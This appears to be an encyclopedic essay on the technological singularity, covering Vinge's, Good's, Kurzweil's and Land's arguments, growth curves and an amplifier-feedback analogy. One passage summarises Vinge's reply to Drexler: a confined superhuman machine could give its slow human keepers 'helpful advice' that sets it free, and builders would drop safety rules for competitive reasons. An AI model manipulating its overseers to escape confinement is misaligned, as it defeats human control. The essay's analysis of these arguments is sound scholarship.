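# Whether a technological singularity is inevitable and whether the idea has meaning

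## What people have meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed break in human history, caused by runaway technological progress, after which earlier ways of understanding human affairs would no longer apply. Most writers who expect one think it would come from machines that design better machines. They disagree about nearly everything else, including whether it would be a moment or a period, whether anyone can predict its date and whether people could stop it. Some critics doubt that the phrase has a definite meaning. Some of this disagreement is about the world, and some arises because people use one word for several different events.

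Mathematicians were the first to use the word, for a point where a function is not well-behaved, in the simplest case because its value goes to infinity. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Singularity* gives the centre of a black hole as an example. In theory, all the mass there is compressed into a vanishing volume, gravity becomes infinite, and the graph stops giving physically meaningful results. Most physicists take such an infinity as a sign that their theory fails at that point, and few think that nature contains an infinite quantity. Anyone who fits a curve to history and finds that it reaches infinity on some date must likewise decide whether the curve fails there or the quantity really becomes infinite.

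### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in print to describe a point in human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

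Ulam's account consists of that one sentence. He was paraphrasing a conversation between two people, and he did not say which of them chose the word or mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value over and over, so that it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. If the two mathematicians meant the phrase technically, they had in mind a loss of all pattern more than a rise to infinity. But they may have used "essential" only to mean "important".

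In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

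Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he called it only more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so that forecast failed. Its failure is not evidence about whether such a machine would cause an explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, made "singularity" the name of an event. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, though Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In the column, he compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and said that nobody could understand the world beyond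 it. He wrote that authors who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he gave the idea its best-known statement. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and listed four ways it might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also decided that Ulam's sentence was not quite a precedent, because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

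The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. The questions and answers that accompany the book set the date at 2045. Kurzweil too quoted Ulam's sentence. Vinge thought Ulam had come close to the idea without reaching it, but Kurzweil read the sentence as an early statement of his own view that human progress is exponential, a word Ulam had not used.

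### Three senses of the word

By 2007 the term's uses had diverged enough for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, to sort them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. For each school he stated a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past will expect too little change. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as artificial intelligence will arrive.

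Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, uses "singularity" to mean a point past which people today cannot foresee events. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

For Good and Yudkowsky, a singularity means an intelligence explosion. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away, as a nuclear chain reaction does when each fission sets off more than one other on average, and that machine ability then rises far past the human level before it meets physical limits.

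Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That forecaster assumes that people can predict what superhuman minds will produce, which Vinge's school denies. The forecaster also assumes that those minds will do research at the pace human engineers did, which anyone who expects an intelligence explosion denies.

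Some hypothetical cases show more clearly how these senses differ. Suppose that technology keeps doubling at a fixed rate for a century, but no machine ever becomes more intelligent than a person. Change accelerates throughout without an intelligence explosion, and forecasters do better than ever. Or suppose that engineers build one superhuman machine, but it finds the next improvement as hard as they would have. Its plans might be opaque to everyone, which would create a horizon without an explosion. An explosion might also begin after forty years of stagnation, with no smooth curve from which to predict its date.

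A prediction horizon is a reason to distrust the forecasts that steady acceleration supports. The conflict is limited, though, because a forecast can be about when an event will arrive or about what comes after it. Vinge denied that anyone could describe life after the singularity, but he still gave a twenty-five-year window for its arrival. Kurzweil compared his singularity to the event horizon of a black hole because biological brains find it hard to see past it. He still argued that people can draw useful conclusions about what lies beyond, as physicists do about black holes they have never entered.

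The comparison to a black hole is ambiguous because people borrow two different features of it. One is the centre, where the equations fail. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science, and with them the ability to predict, would break down there. The other is the event horizon, a surface further out, from inside which no light escapes. The laws of physics can still hold at that surface. Vinge's column used the centre, while Kurzweil and Yudkowsky used the horizon. The horizon comparison is a much weaker claim, since events that outsiders cannot see may still follow laws.

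### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

People who argue about a singularity usually have a growth curve in mind, and the type of curve matters a great deal. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so that its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast as the quantity rises that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5, where *t* is the number of years.

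| Year | Linear, 1 + *t*/5 | Exponential, 2^(*t*/5) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.94 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 100 | 21 | 1,048,576 | no value |

The readings for years 0 and 5 are not enough to tell the three quantities apart. They differ in how long successive doublings take. The exponential quantity takes 5 years for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years for its first doubling, 2.5 for its second and 1.25 for its third. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … is exactly 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In year 10 the formula involves division by zero and has no value, and this date is called its finite-time singularity.

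The equations show the same thing. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. In hyperbolic growth of the kind in the table, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Starting from *x*₀, the solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), whose denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀). In the table *x*₀ is 1 and *k* is 0.1, which gives year 10.

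A quantity can have an ever-shorter doubling time without becoming infinite by any finite date. Kurzweil says that the history of technology often displays "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The later doubling times then shrink roughly in the proportions 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. The sum of such fractions grows without limit, so the quantity becomes enormous but stays finite on every date. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which leaves open how fast the intervals would shrink. If each generation took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many generations before some finite date. If the intervals shrank only as slowly as Kurzweil's doubling times, there would be no such date.

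In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objected to the term "singularity" itself. He observed that the function 1/(1 − *t*) has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 1 while 2^*t* has none, and that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for growth of the second kind. Kurzweil granted in his opening chapter that growth rates would still be finite. He claimed only that they would be steep enough to look like a rupture to people without enhanced brains, so his singularity depends on the observer.

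### "Inevitable" and "meaningful"

People who call the singularity inevitable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who call a singularity inevitable may mean that it follows from a law of nature. Kurzweil comes closest to this view. He treats exponential growth as a feature of every evolutionary process, including technology, and thinks that the fortunes of individual projects and companies average out, as the motions of individual molecules do in a gas. Supporting such a claim requires long records and some reason to think that the pattern in them will continue.

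Good claimed that an explosion must follow if an ultraintelligent machine exists. Medieval logicians distinguished the necessity of such a consequence from the necessity of the thing that follows. For example, it may be certain that a glass will break if somebody drops it from a roof, but people can know this without knowing whether the glass will break. They can still use what they know to keep the glass whole, and a proof of Good's conditional would likewise be useful to anyone who wanted to prevent an explosion.

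The remaining claim is that nobody could stop the singularity. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban would only leave that advantage to somebody else. This is a claim about rivalry between people, so the evidence for or against it lies in the history of bans, treaties and races. Competition might make the singularity unstoppable even if no law of nature guarantees it. Vinge's claim was also conditional, since he allowed that thinking machines might be out of reach, for example because single neurons compute far more than most researchers suppose.

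"Meaningful" also needs clarifying. One question is whether the term has a definition: what grows, in what units, and how much growth counts as a singularity. Walsh pointed out that how dramatic the growth looks can depend on the units, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A definition can also be clear but useless. Yudkowsky recalled that the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Any growth that speeds up and then levels off has such a moment, so nothing interesting follows from its existence.

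Some versions of the claim are easier to test than others. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong. Vinge's forecast can be checked when its window closes at the end of 2030. The claim that technology will one day irreversibly transform human life is much harder to disprove if it gives no threshold or date.

A definition of the singularity can be clear and testable even if nobody can say what would follow the event, just as people can use the word "death" without difficulty while disagreeing about what comes after it. Suppose a laboratory defines the singularity as the day on which a machine, without human help, first designs a machine better at design than itself. An inspector could check whether this had happened without knowing what the world would be like ten years later.

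### Where the four views stand

Someone who calls the singularity both unavoidable and indescribable means a prediction horizon that nobody could stop us from reaching. The two claims are consistent as long as people on this side of the event can define and recognise it, and only its aftermath is indescribable. Vinge is the natural spokesman for this view, but he held it with reservations. In 1993 he wrote that maybe the singularity would not happen at all, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

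Some people who define the singularity in terms of accelerating change think forecasters can date it, relying on something like a law of how change accelerates. They think that the term has a definition, that the prediction can be checked when the date arrives, and that we can say a good deal about what happens afterward. But exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the formula alone can't give a date, and forecasters have to choose a threshold. Kurzweil chose the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. A different multiple would have given him a different year.

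People who think a singularity depends on conditions mean an intelligence explosion, and they claim only that it will happen if the conditions are met. Their main question is whether each round of improvement is large enough to set off the next. They can accept Good's description of this loop while doubting his "unquestionably". They can't give a date until someone measures the conditions, and they have no reason yet to think people are powerless, since people may control some of those conditions.

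If the idea of a singularity has no definite meaning, it can't describe something inevitable or improbable. Critics who find the idea ill-defined sometimes call it improbable anyway. Walsh avoided this inconsistency by assuming, for the sake of argument, that intelligence can be measured on some reasonable scale. He then argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely, though he expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years of 2016.

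The critics can also point to recent usage. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but also that it was all one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This description is compatible with Kurzweil's definition, because he always meant a period of very fast change. It fits Vinge's only if minds greater than ours are already driving the progress. It does not fit the mathematical sense, because an exponential curve has no singularity at any time.

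## The view that it is unavoidable and cannot be described

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper given at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) made the best-known case that people can neither prevent a singularity nor foresee what follows it. He had two separate arguments, one about what rival groups will do before superhuman machines exist and one about how much anyone can predict of the time after. He wrote both as running prose, but numbered steps make it easier to see what each depends on.

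### Why Vinge thought no ban would hold

1. With enough technical progress, people can create intelligence greater than their own.
2. Each advance in automation on the way there gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so compelling that if some people forbid themselves an advance, somebody else will make it first.
4. So a law or custom against such machines affects who builds them, but not whether anyone does.
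5. Therefore somebody will create greater-than-human intelligence.

Vinge thought a singularity would be unavoidable even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He had in mind laws like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* that forbids building a machine "in the form of the mind of man".

Much of the argument's force comes from step 2, which applies to every advance along the way, so nobody has to want a singularity. A bank buys software that catches more fraud, an air force buys a better autopilot, and each purchase makes sense whatever the buyer thinks about superhuman machines. Banning only the final machine would leave all this work legal, and banning the work would mean giving up large benefits.

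Step 3 is weaker. When one country bans a technology, "someone else" plainly means its rivals. But if all governments enforced the same ban, "someone else" would have to be a government that cheats or a group working in secret, and Vinge gave no reason to think that either could finish developing the technology. The record of bans on other valuable technologies is the natural place to look for such a reason.

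Vinge was also less definite about whether the progress is avoidable than his abstract suggests. In the abstract, he stated flatly that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after, then asked, "Is such progress avoidable?" His section on that question begins, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all". He then argues that it will happen if it can, and later calls it "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". The last part of that phrase makes the claim depend on step 1 again, since competition can't produce a machine that technology doesn't allow.

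Vinge took the doubt about step 1 seriously. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while the majority expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. Vinge wrote that if single neurons were as powerful as another minority suspected, hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work it needed.

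In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the claim of inevitability to Vinge's 1983 column, where he was more certain that the singularity would come than about how it would. They note that he added the competition argument ten years later. They class him as a "strong" believer, for whom these mechanisms guarantee a radical transformation. Their example of a "weak" believer is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought such a transformation likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. This contrast fits Vinge's abstract better than the rest of his paper, which already includes the feasibility condition.

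Fisher and Severini also observe that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. This bears directly on step 3, because a government that thinks its rivals will build the machine regardless has a reason to build it too. Wide acceptance of Vinge's conclusion would therefore help make his premise true, while wide confidence in a ban would have the opposite effect.

Vinge used competition again to answer people who accept that someone will build the machine but hope to keep it harmless. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results. In reply, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over some years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner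 free. Builders might instead write rules into the machine's mind. But Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted kind.

### The opaque wall

Vinge's argument about the aftermath has different premises.

1. People forecast with models drawn from a world in which human beings were the most capable minds.
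2. Once greater minds drive progress, it will go much faster, and part of it will be the creation of still greater minds.
3. Those minds will differ from ours in kind as well as speed, about as much as ours differ from the minds of other animals.
4. So our models will fail once such minds are driving events.
5. Therefore nobody today can say what the world will be like after that.

It is possible to accept one of the two arguments and reject the other. A diplomat might believe that a treaty against building a superhuman machine would hold, but also that no one could foresee what the world would be like if one were built. An economist might think that nothing can prevent the machine and that its effects are quite easy to estimate.

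Vinge said that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from real science increasingly felt an "opaque wall" across the future. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations put it in the near future. Even empires spanning the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to a time after human beings. This is evidence about novelists, who need characters that readers can follow. A future that is useless for a novel might still allow some forecasts, such as how much energy a civilisation could draw from its star.

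The argument depends mostly on step 3. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If machines were only fast, people could still follow their work after a delay, as a mathematician may check in a month a proof that took a team ten years. The claim that the singularity cannot be described therefore depends on strong superhumanity, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

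In 2007 Vinge said that events beyond the singularity were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The comparison illustrates a very large gap between minds, but it is not evidence that the gap between people and their machines would be that large. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had already argued with him on a mailing list about whether people could understand such minds. Vinge (2005) used milder words in his notes for a talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He wrote that what comes after a singularity is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

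### Nick Land's version

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes the cult following he had gained there for his radical anti-humanism and wild predictions about technology. In his 1994 talk *Meltdown*, Land announced that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". The text is part theory and part cyberpunk fiction, and much of it is hard to paraphrase. Roughly, Land claims that trade and technology have been speeding each other up since the Renaissance and dissolving social order, until markets "learn to manufacture intelligence".

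Land explained the mechanism more plainly in a much later essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He thinks capitalism works by positive feedback between commerce and industry, unlike a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to keep a room at one temperature. For example, a factory's profits pay for better machines, which make cheaper goods, which sell to more people and bring in more profit. He wrote that this circuit "has no conceivable meaning beside self-amplification" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

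Vinge's argument depends on people wanting things and fearing that their rivals will get them first, so it would fail if they stopped being rivals. Land gives people a much smaller part. Epoch Magazine reads him as treating the usual actors in histories of capitalism, such as traders and empires, as surface effects of a runaway process. Land calls people's resistance to that process the "Human Security System", which Triple Ampersand (2025) explains as a kind of negative feedback that always pushes toward balance.

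Land therefore has to show that the amplification will always overcome the resistance. e-flux quotes him as saying that capitalism "has no external limit". That would be enough if it were true, but positive feedback alone doesn't show that it is. An amplifier whose output feeds back into its input, for example, gets louder only until it reaches the limit set by its power supply.

Land also makes his claim hard to test. In the later essay, he says that anything able to feed social acceleration consistently will be capital "necessarily, or by essence". This makes capital the only possible driver of acceleration by definition, but leaves open whether the acceleration will continue. He could call even a century of slow growth an inhibition of the process. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical reply, accuses him of holding a position that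 "immunizes itself against reasons", which seems fair on this point.

Land's later politics also fit badly with the idea that nobody can affect the process. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona reports that Land came to despise universities, the media and state bureaucracies for obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity". If these institutions can obstruct it, people have some influence over at least its timing.

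Vinge and Land also have different reasons for thinking that the outcome is beyond us. Vinge's superhuman minds would have thoughts and purposes that we couldn't grasp, just as a flatworm can't follow the plot or music of an opera. Land's circuit, by contrast, has no purpose to grasp. Triple Ampersand quotes Land's 1995 essay "Hypervirus", where he replaced the question "What does it mean?" with "How does it spread?" But a process can lack a purpose and still be easy to understand. A nuclear chain reaction has no purpose, for example, yet physicists predict it very well.

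Land needs some further reason why the process is opaque, and in *Meltdown* he gave two. His first is that knowledge of the process feeds back into it and adds to the disorder, much as a forecast of a shortage can cause one by prompting people to stock up. His second is that no theory would predict the behavior of "connectionist" artificial intelligence systems, now usually called neural networks. He contrasted these with expert systems, which follow rules that programmers specify in advance, and wrote that "No one knows what to expect."

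*Meltdown* also contains a list of dates, which Land called compression thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. Each gap is exactly half the one before, from 256 years down to 1. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to one year, so infinitely many thresholds fit in before 2012. This is a finite-time singularity, although Land called the curve "logistic", which usually means one that levels off. Such regular gaps look more like arithmetic than a record of events, and Land didn't say what happened in 1756 or 1884. The list failed as a forecast. Land may never have meant it as one, but in that case it isn't evidence of acceleration either.

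In an earlier essay, *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. If he meant this literally, the outcome would be fixed, because something that already exists in the future can't fail to arrive. But he doesn't explain in the passage how a later event could cause an earlier one. He may have meant only that capitalism looks, in hindsight, as if something were steering it toward intelligent machines. Many processes look like that once we know how they ended, so this reading adds nothing to the case for inevitability.

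### What exactly is inevitable

The claims that the singularity is unavoidable and that it cannot be described seem to contradict each other. Someone who says that an event must happen has to be able to say which event. If nobody can say anything about the singularity, then "the singularity is inevitable" means only that something will happen, which is true of any future.

The best answer is to separate the transition from its aftermath, as people do when they talk about death. People can describe the transition, in which machines take over the design of machines and become better at it than people, but not what the machines will do afterward.

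Vinge defined the singularity by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but he also called it "a point where our models must be discarded". The competition argument supports only the prediction that such intelligence will be created, because it is about rivals trying to build better machines. The opaque-wall argument is that our models will fail once that intelligence exists. Together, the two arguments form a consistent claim that if people can build such machines, somebody will, and nobody will be able to say beforehand what follows.

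In the 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than 100 hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting years. He allowed that people might argue afterwards about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. A description of the transition can be useful without settling those dates, just as historians' accounts of the Industrial Revolution are.

But anyone who says the aftermath is indescribable cannot consistently promise that it will be good or warn that it will be bad. Land was inconsistent in this way when he wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" in the same text in which he said that no one knew what to expect. Vinge did this more often. In 1993 he thought the time after the singularity could be "pretty bad" and gave human extinction as one possibility. He also compared that world with the ways people treat animals, and imagined minds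 about equal to ours serving inside devices or larger minds, some perhaps doing only signal processing. On the hopeful side, he wrote of immortality and of minds that could merge and copy parts of themselves.

In a 2007 talk, Vinge went further and forecast what superhuman minds would want. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he doubted that the machines would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. Someone asked how long the dangerous period would last, when the machines were clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain. He answered, "About four hours," though he may have been joking.

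Vinge's practical advice would also make little sense if nothing could be known about what follows the singularity. He argued that nobody could prevent it but that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", as someone who starts an avalanche might choose where to start it. That freedom is useful only if some initial conditions lead to better results than others and people can tell roughly which. Vinge conceded that the right choice might not be clear, but if the results were completely unknowable, nobody could ever have a reason to prefer one choice for the sake of what follows.

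He could avoid this problem by keeping to his milder 2005 claim that the aftermath is only harder to know about. He could then offer his promises and warnings again as guesses, each needing its own evidence. But everyone else could offer theirs on the same terms, and he would have to give up the view that nothing can be said about the aftermath.

Even if nothing after a singularity can be described, people who value what they have may still refuse to gamble on it, since they need only suppose that they might lose. This warning is weak, because without knowing the odds they cannot say how large the danger is or compare it with the dangers of waiting.

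### Vinge's talk on what happens if it doesn't come

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking over thousands of years, Vinge (2007) accepted that being unable to see past a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". To have anything useful to tell his audience, he had to suppose that no singularity would occur.

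Vinge still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The foundation's summary says he called it the most likely outcome, which is a stronger claim. The most likely non-catastrophic outcome could still have a probability well under one half if catastrophes are likely enough. Two years earlier he had called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", and in another talk, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he had offered four scenarios to avoid "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

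He suggested that a singularity might never come if programmers never worked out how to write the software. In the September 2005 talk, he had proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software increases only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so hardware could grow exponentially for decades while software improved only linearly.

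By 2007 Vinge had worked out a scenario in which ever larger software projects fail and customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers then slow down, so Moore's law ends without having reached a physical limit. Materials research stagnates too, partly for lack of new computers. He called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined old people in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

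He sketched three ways that human history might continue from there.

- In "A Return to MADness", nations go back to threatening each other with nuclear destruction, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully to around three billion, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people who live for centuries take a personal interest in the distant future.
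- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters knock civilisation down again and again, and it recovers each time with the help of archaeologists and people who dig through old software.

Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time scenario was much more plausible than the Golden Age scenario. He mainly recommended building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that a single disaster couldn't wipe out humanity.

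None of this contradicts Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can. In the Age of Failed Dreams, nobody bans anything and the rivals still want better machines, but step 1 of the competition argument is false. Catastrophe is a more serious problem for his claim. He listed it in the 2005 notes as another way for the singularity not to happen, and a nuclear war could prevent people from building a machine that was possible. His claim therefore needs a further condition, that civilisation lasts long enough. The rivalry between states that he relied on to show that no ban would hold also makes this condition less secure.

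## The comparison with feedback in an amplifier

Good and Land both argued from positive feedback, in which a process's output returns to its input and increases the output further. In Good's loop, machines design machines, and in Land's, profits pay for better factories. Neither gave a test for whether a loop will run away or die down, but electrical engineers have one, because they face the same problem when a microphone is too near a loudspeaker.

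A microphone turns a sound into a small voltage, an amplifier multiplies the voltage, and a loudspeaker turns the result into a louder sound. Some of this sound crosses the room, enters the microphone and goes round again. It fades if it comes back weaker each time, but if it comes back stronger, it grows with every trip until the system howls. The encyclopedia article *Positive feedback* explains that the loop also amplifies random noise, so this can happen without anyone speaking.

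In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the howl to show that feedback proceeds in steps. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step in volume lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In most rooms the steps are too short to hear. Ord uses the howl only to make this point about timing, but the engineering behind it also bears on whether a runaway is inevitable and whether anyone could make sense of the result.

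### The gain formula

Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by *A*, the forward gain, and a fraction *B* of its output returns to the input. If *x* is the original signal and *y* is the output, the amplifier receives *x* + *By*, so *y* = *A*(*x* + *By*). Solving for *y* gives the total gain:

*y*/*x* = *A*/(1 − *AB*)

The product *AB* is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a signal. The electronics tutorial *The Concept of Feedback* has a plus sign in the same formula because it deals with negative feedback, where the circuit subtracts the returned signal instead of adding it, as positive feedback does.

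Following the signal round the loop gives the same result. The original signal leaves the amplifier as *Ax*. Part of it returns and comes out as *A*(*AB*)*x*, then as *A*(*AB*)²*x*, and so on. The total is *Ax*(1 + *AB* + (*AB*)² + …), a geometric series that sums to *Ax*/(1 − *AB*) if *AB* is below 1. At 1 or above, the series has no finite sum. Here are some values for a forward gain of 10.

| Loop gain *AB* | Returned fraction *B* | Total gain from the formula | What the output does with a steady input |
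|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | Settles quickly |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 100 | Settles |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 1,000 | Settles slowly |
| 1 | 0.1 | Infinite | Rises by the same amount on every trip until it meets a limit |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | −100 | Rises by a larger amount on every trip until it meets a limit |

Early radio builders used loop gains just below 1. According to *Positive feedback*, regenerative receivers, patented in 1914, could multiply the gain of a single stage by 1,000 or more. The operator had to keep adjusting the feedback because small changes in loop gain had large effects. By the formula, raising the loop gain from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the total gain, and raising it by another 0.005 makes the total gain infinite.

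The −100 in the last row doesn't describe anything a real sound system does. An amplifier with that gain would turn a rising signal into a falling one a hundred times as large. The algebra assumes that the output has settled at a fixed multiple of the input, and −100 is the only multiple that satisfies the equation. In theory, a circuit that started in exactly that state could stay there, but any disturbance would grow by a tenth on each trip around the loop, moving the circuit further from that state.

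In *Feedback*, Tony Kuphaldt (2019) compares this kind of balance to a pendulum standing upright on its pivot. He imagines an amplifier with a gain of 8 whose output feeds into its input. If the output is exactly zero volts, it stays there, but the slightest disturbance drives it as high or as low as the power supply allows.

### From a microvolt to ten volts

Suppose a sound system has a loop gain of 1.1, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go around the loop, and a stray disturbance of one microvolt (a millionth of a volt) enters it. After *n* trips, the disturbance is 1.1^*n* microvolts. If the power supply limits the output to 10 volts, the disturbance can grow by a factor of ten million. That takes ln(10,000,000)/ln(1.1) trips, or about 169, so the output reaches its limit after about 1.7 seconds.

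The disturbance doubles every 73 milliseconds throughout, but its growth would not seem steady to a listener. After a full second it has reached only 14 millivolts, and nearly all the rise in volts comes in the remaining 0.7 seconds. A break can therefore appear sudden without a sudden change in the process that causes it.

The starting noise and the height of the limit make little difference to the timing. A disturbance a thousand times smaller would delay the howl by only about 0.7 seconds, and so would a limit a thousand times higher. The loop gain matters much more. At a gain of 1.01 the rise would take 16 seconds, and at 2 it would take less than a quarter of a second.

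When an amplifier's output reaches its limit, a stronger input no longer produces a stronger output, which is called saturation. The effective loop gain drops until the signal returns at the same strength after each pass, and the howl continues at a constant loudness.

*Stabilization of acoustic modes using Helmholtz and Quarter-Wave resonators* (2018) reports measurements of both stages in a laboratory cavity with a loudspeaker in a feedback loop. The experimenters fitted an exponential curve to the early growth to find its rate. The sound then settled into a steady oscillation whose amplitude was proportional to the square root of that rate, so quadrupling the growth rate only doubled the final amplitude.

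### When a runaway is certain

Engineers describe the threshold with different degrees of confidence. *A Novel Deep Learning Framework for Efficient Multichannel Acoustic Feedback Control* (2025) states that howling occurs whenever the loop gain at certain frequencies exceeds 1. *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids* (2026) states only that a system may become unstable if it breaks the stability condition.

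The caution is justified, because the returning wave also has to arrive in step with the original. If its peaks arrive during the original's troughs, the two partly cancel, and even a strong returning signal may do no harm at that frequency. *Stabilization of acoustic modes using Helmholtz and Quarter-Wave resonators* describes an experiment in which the delay determined whether the loop was stable. If the loop gain is above 1 at some frequency where the sound returns in step, a runaway is certain, because in practice there is always enough noise to start it.

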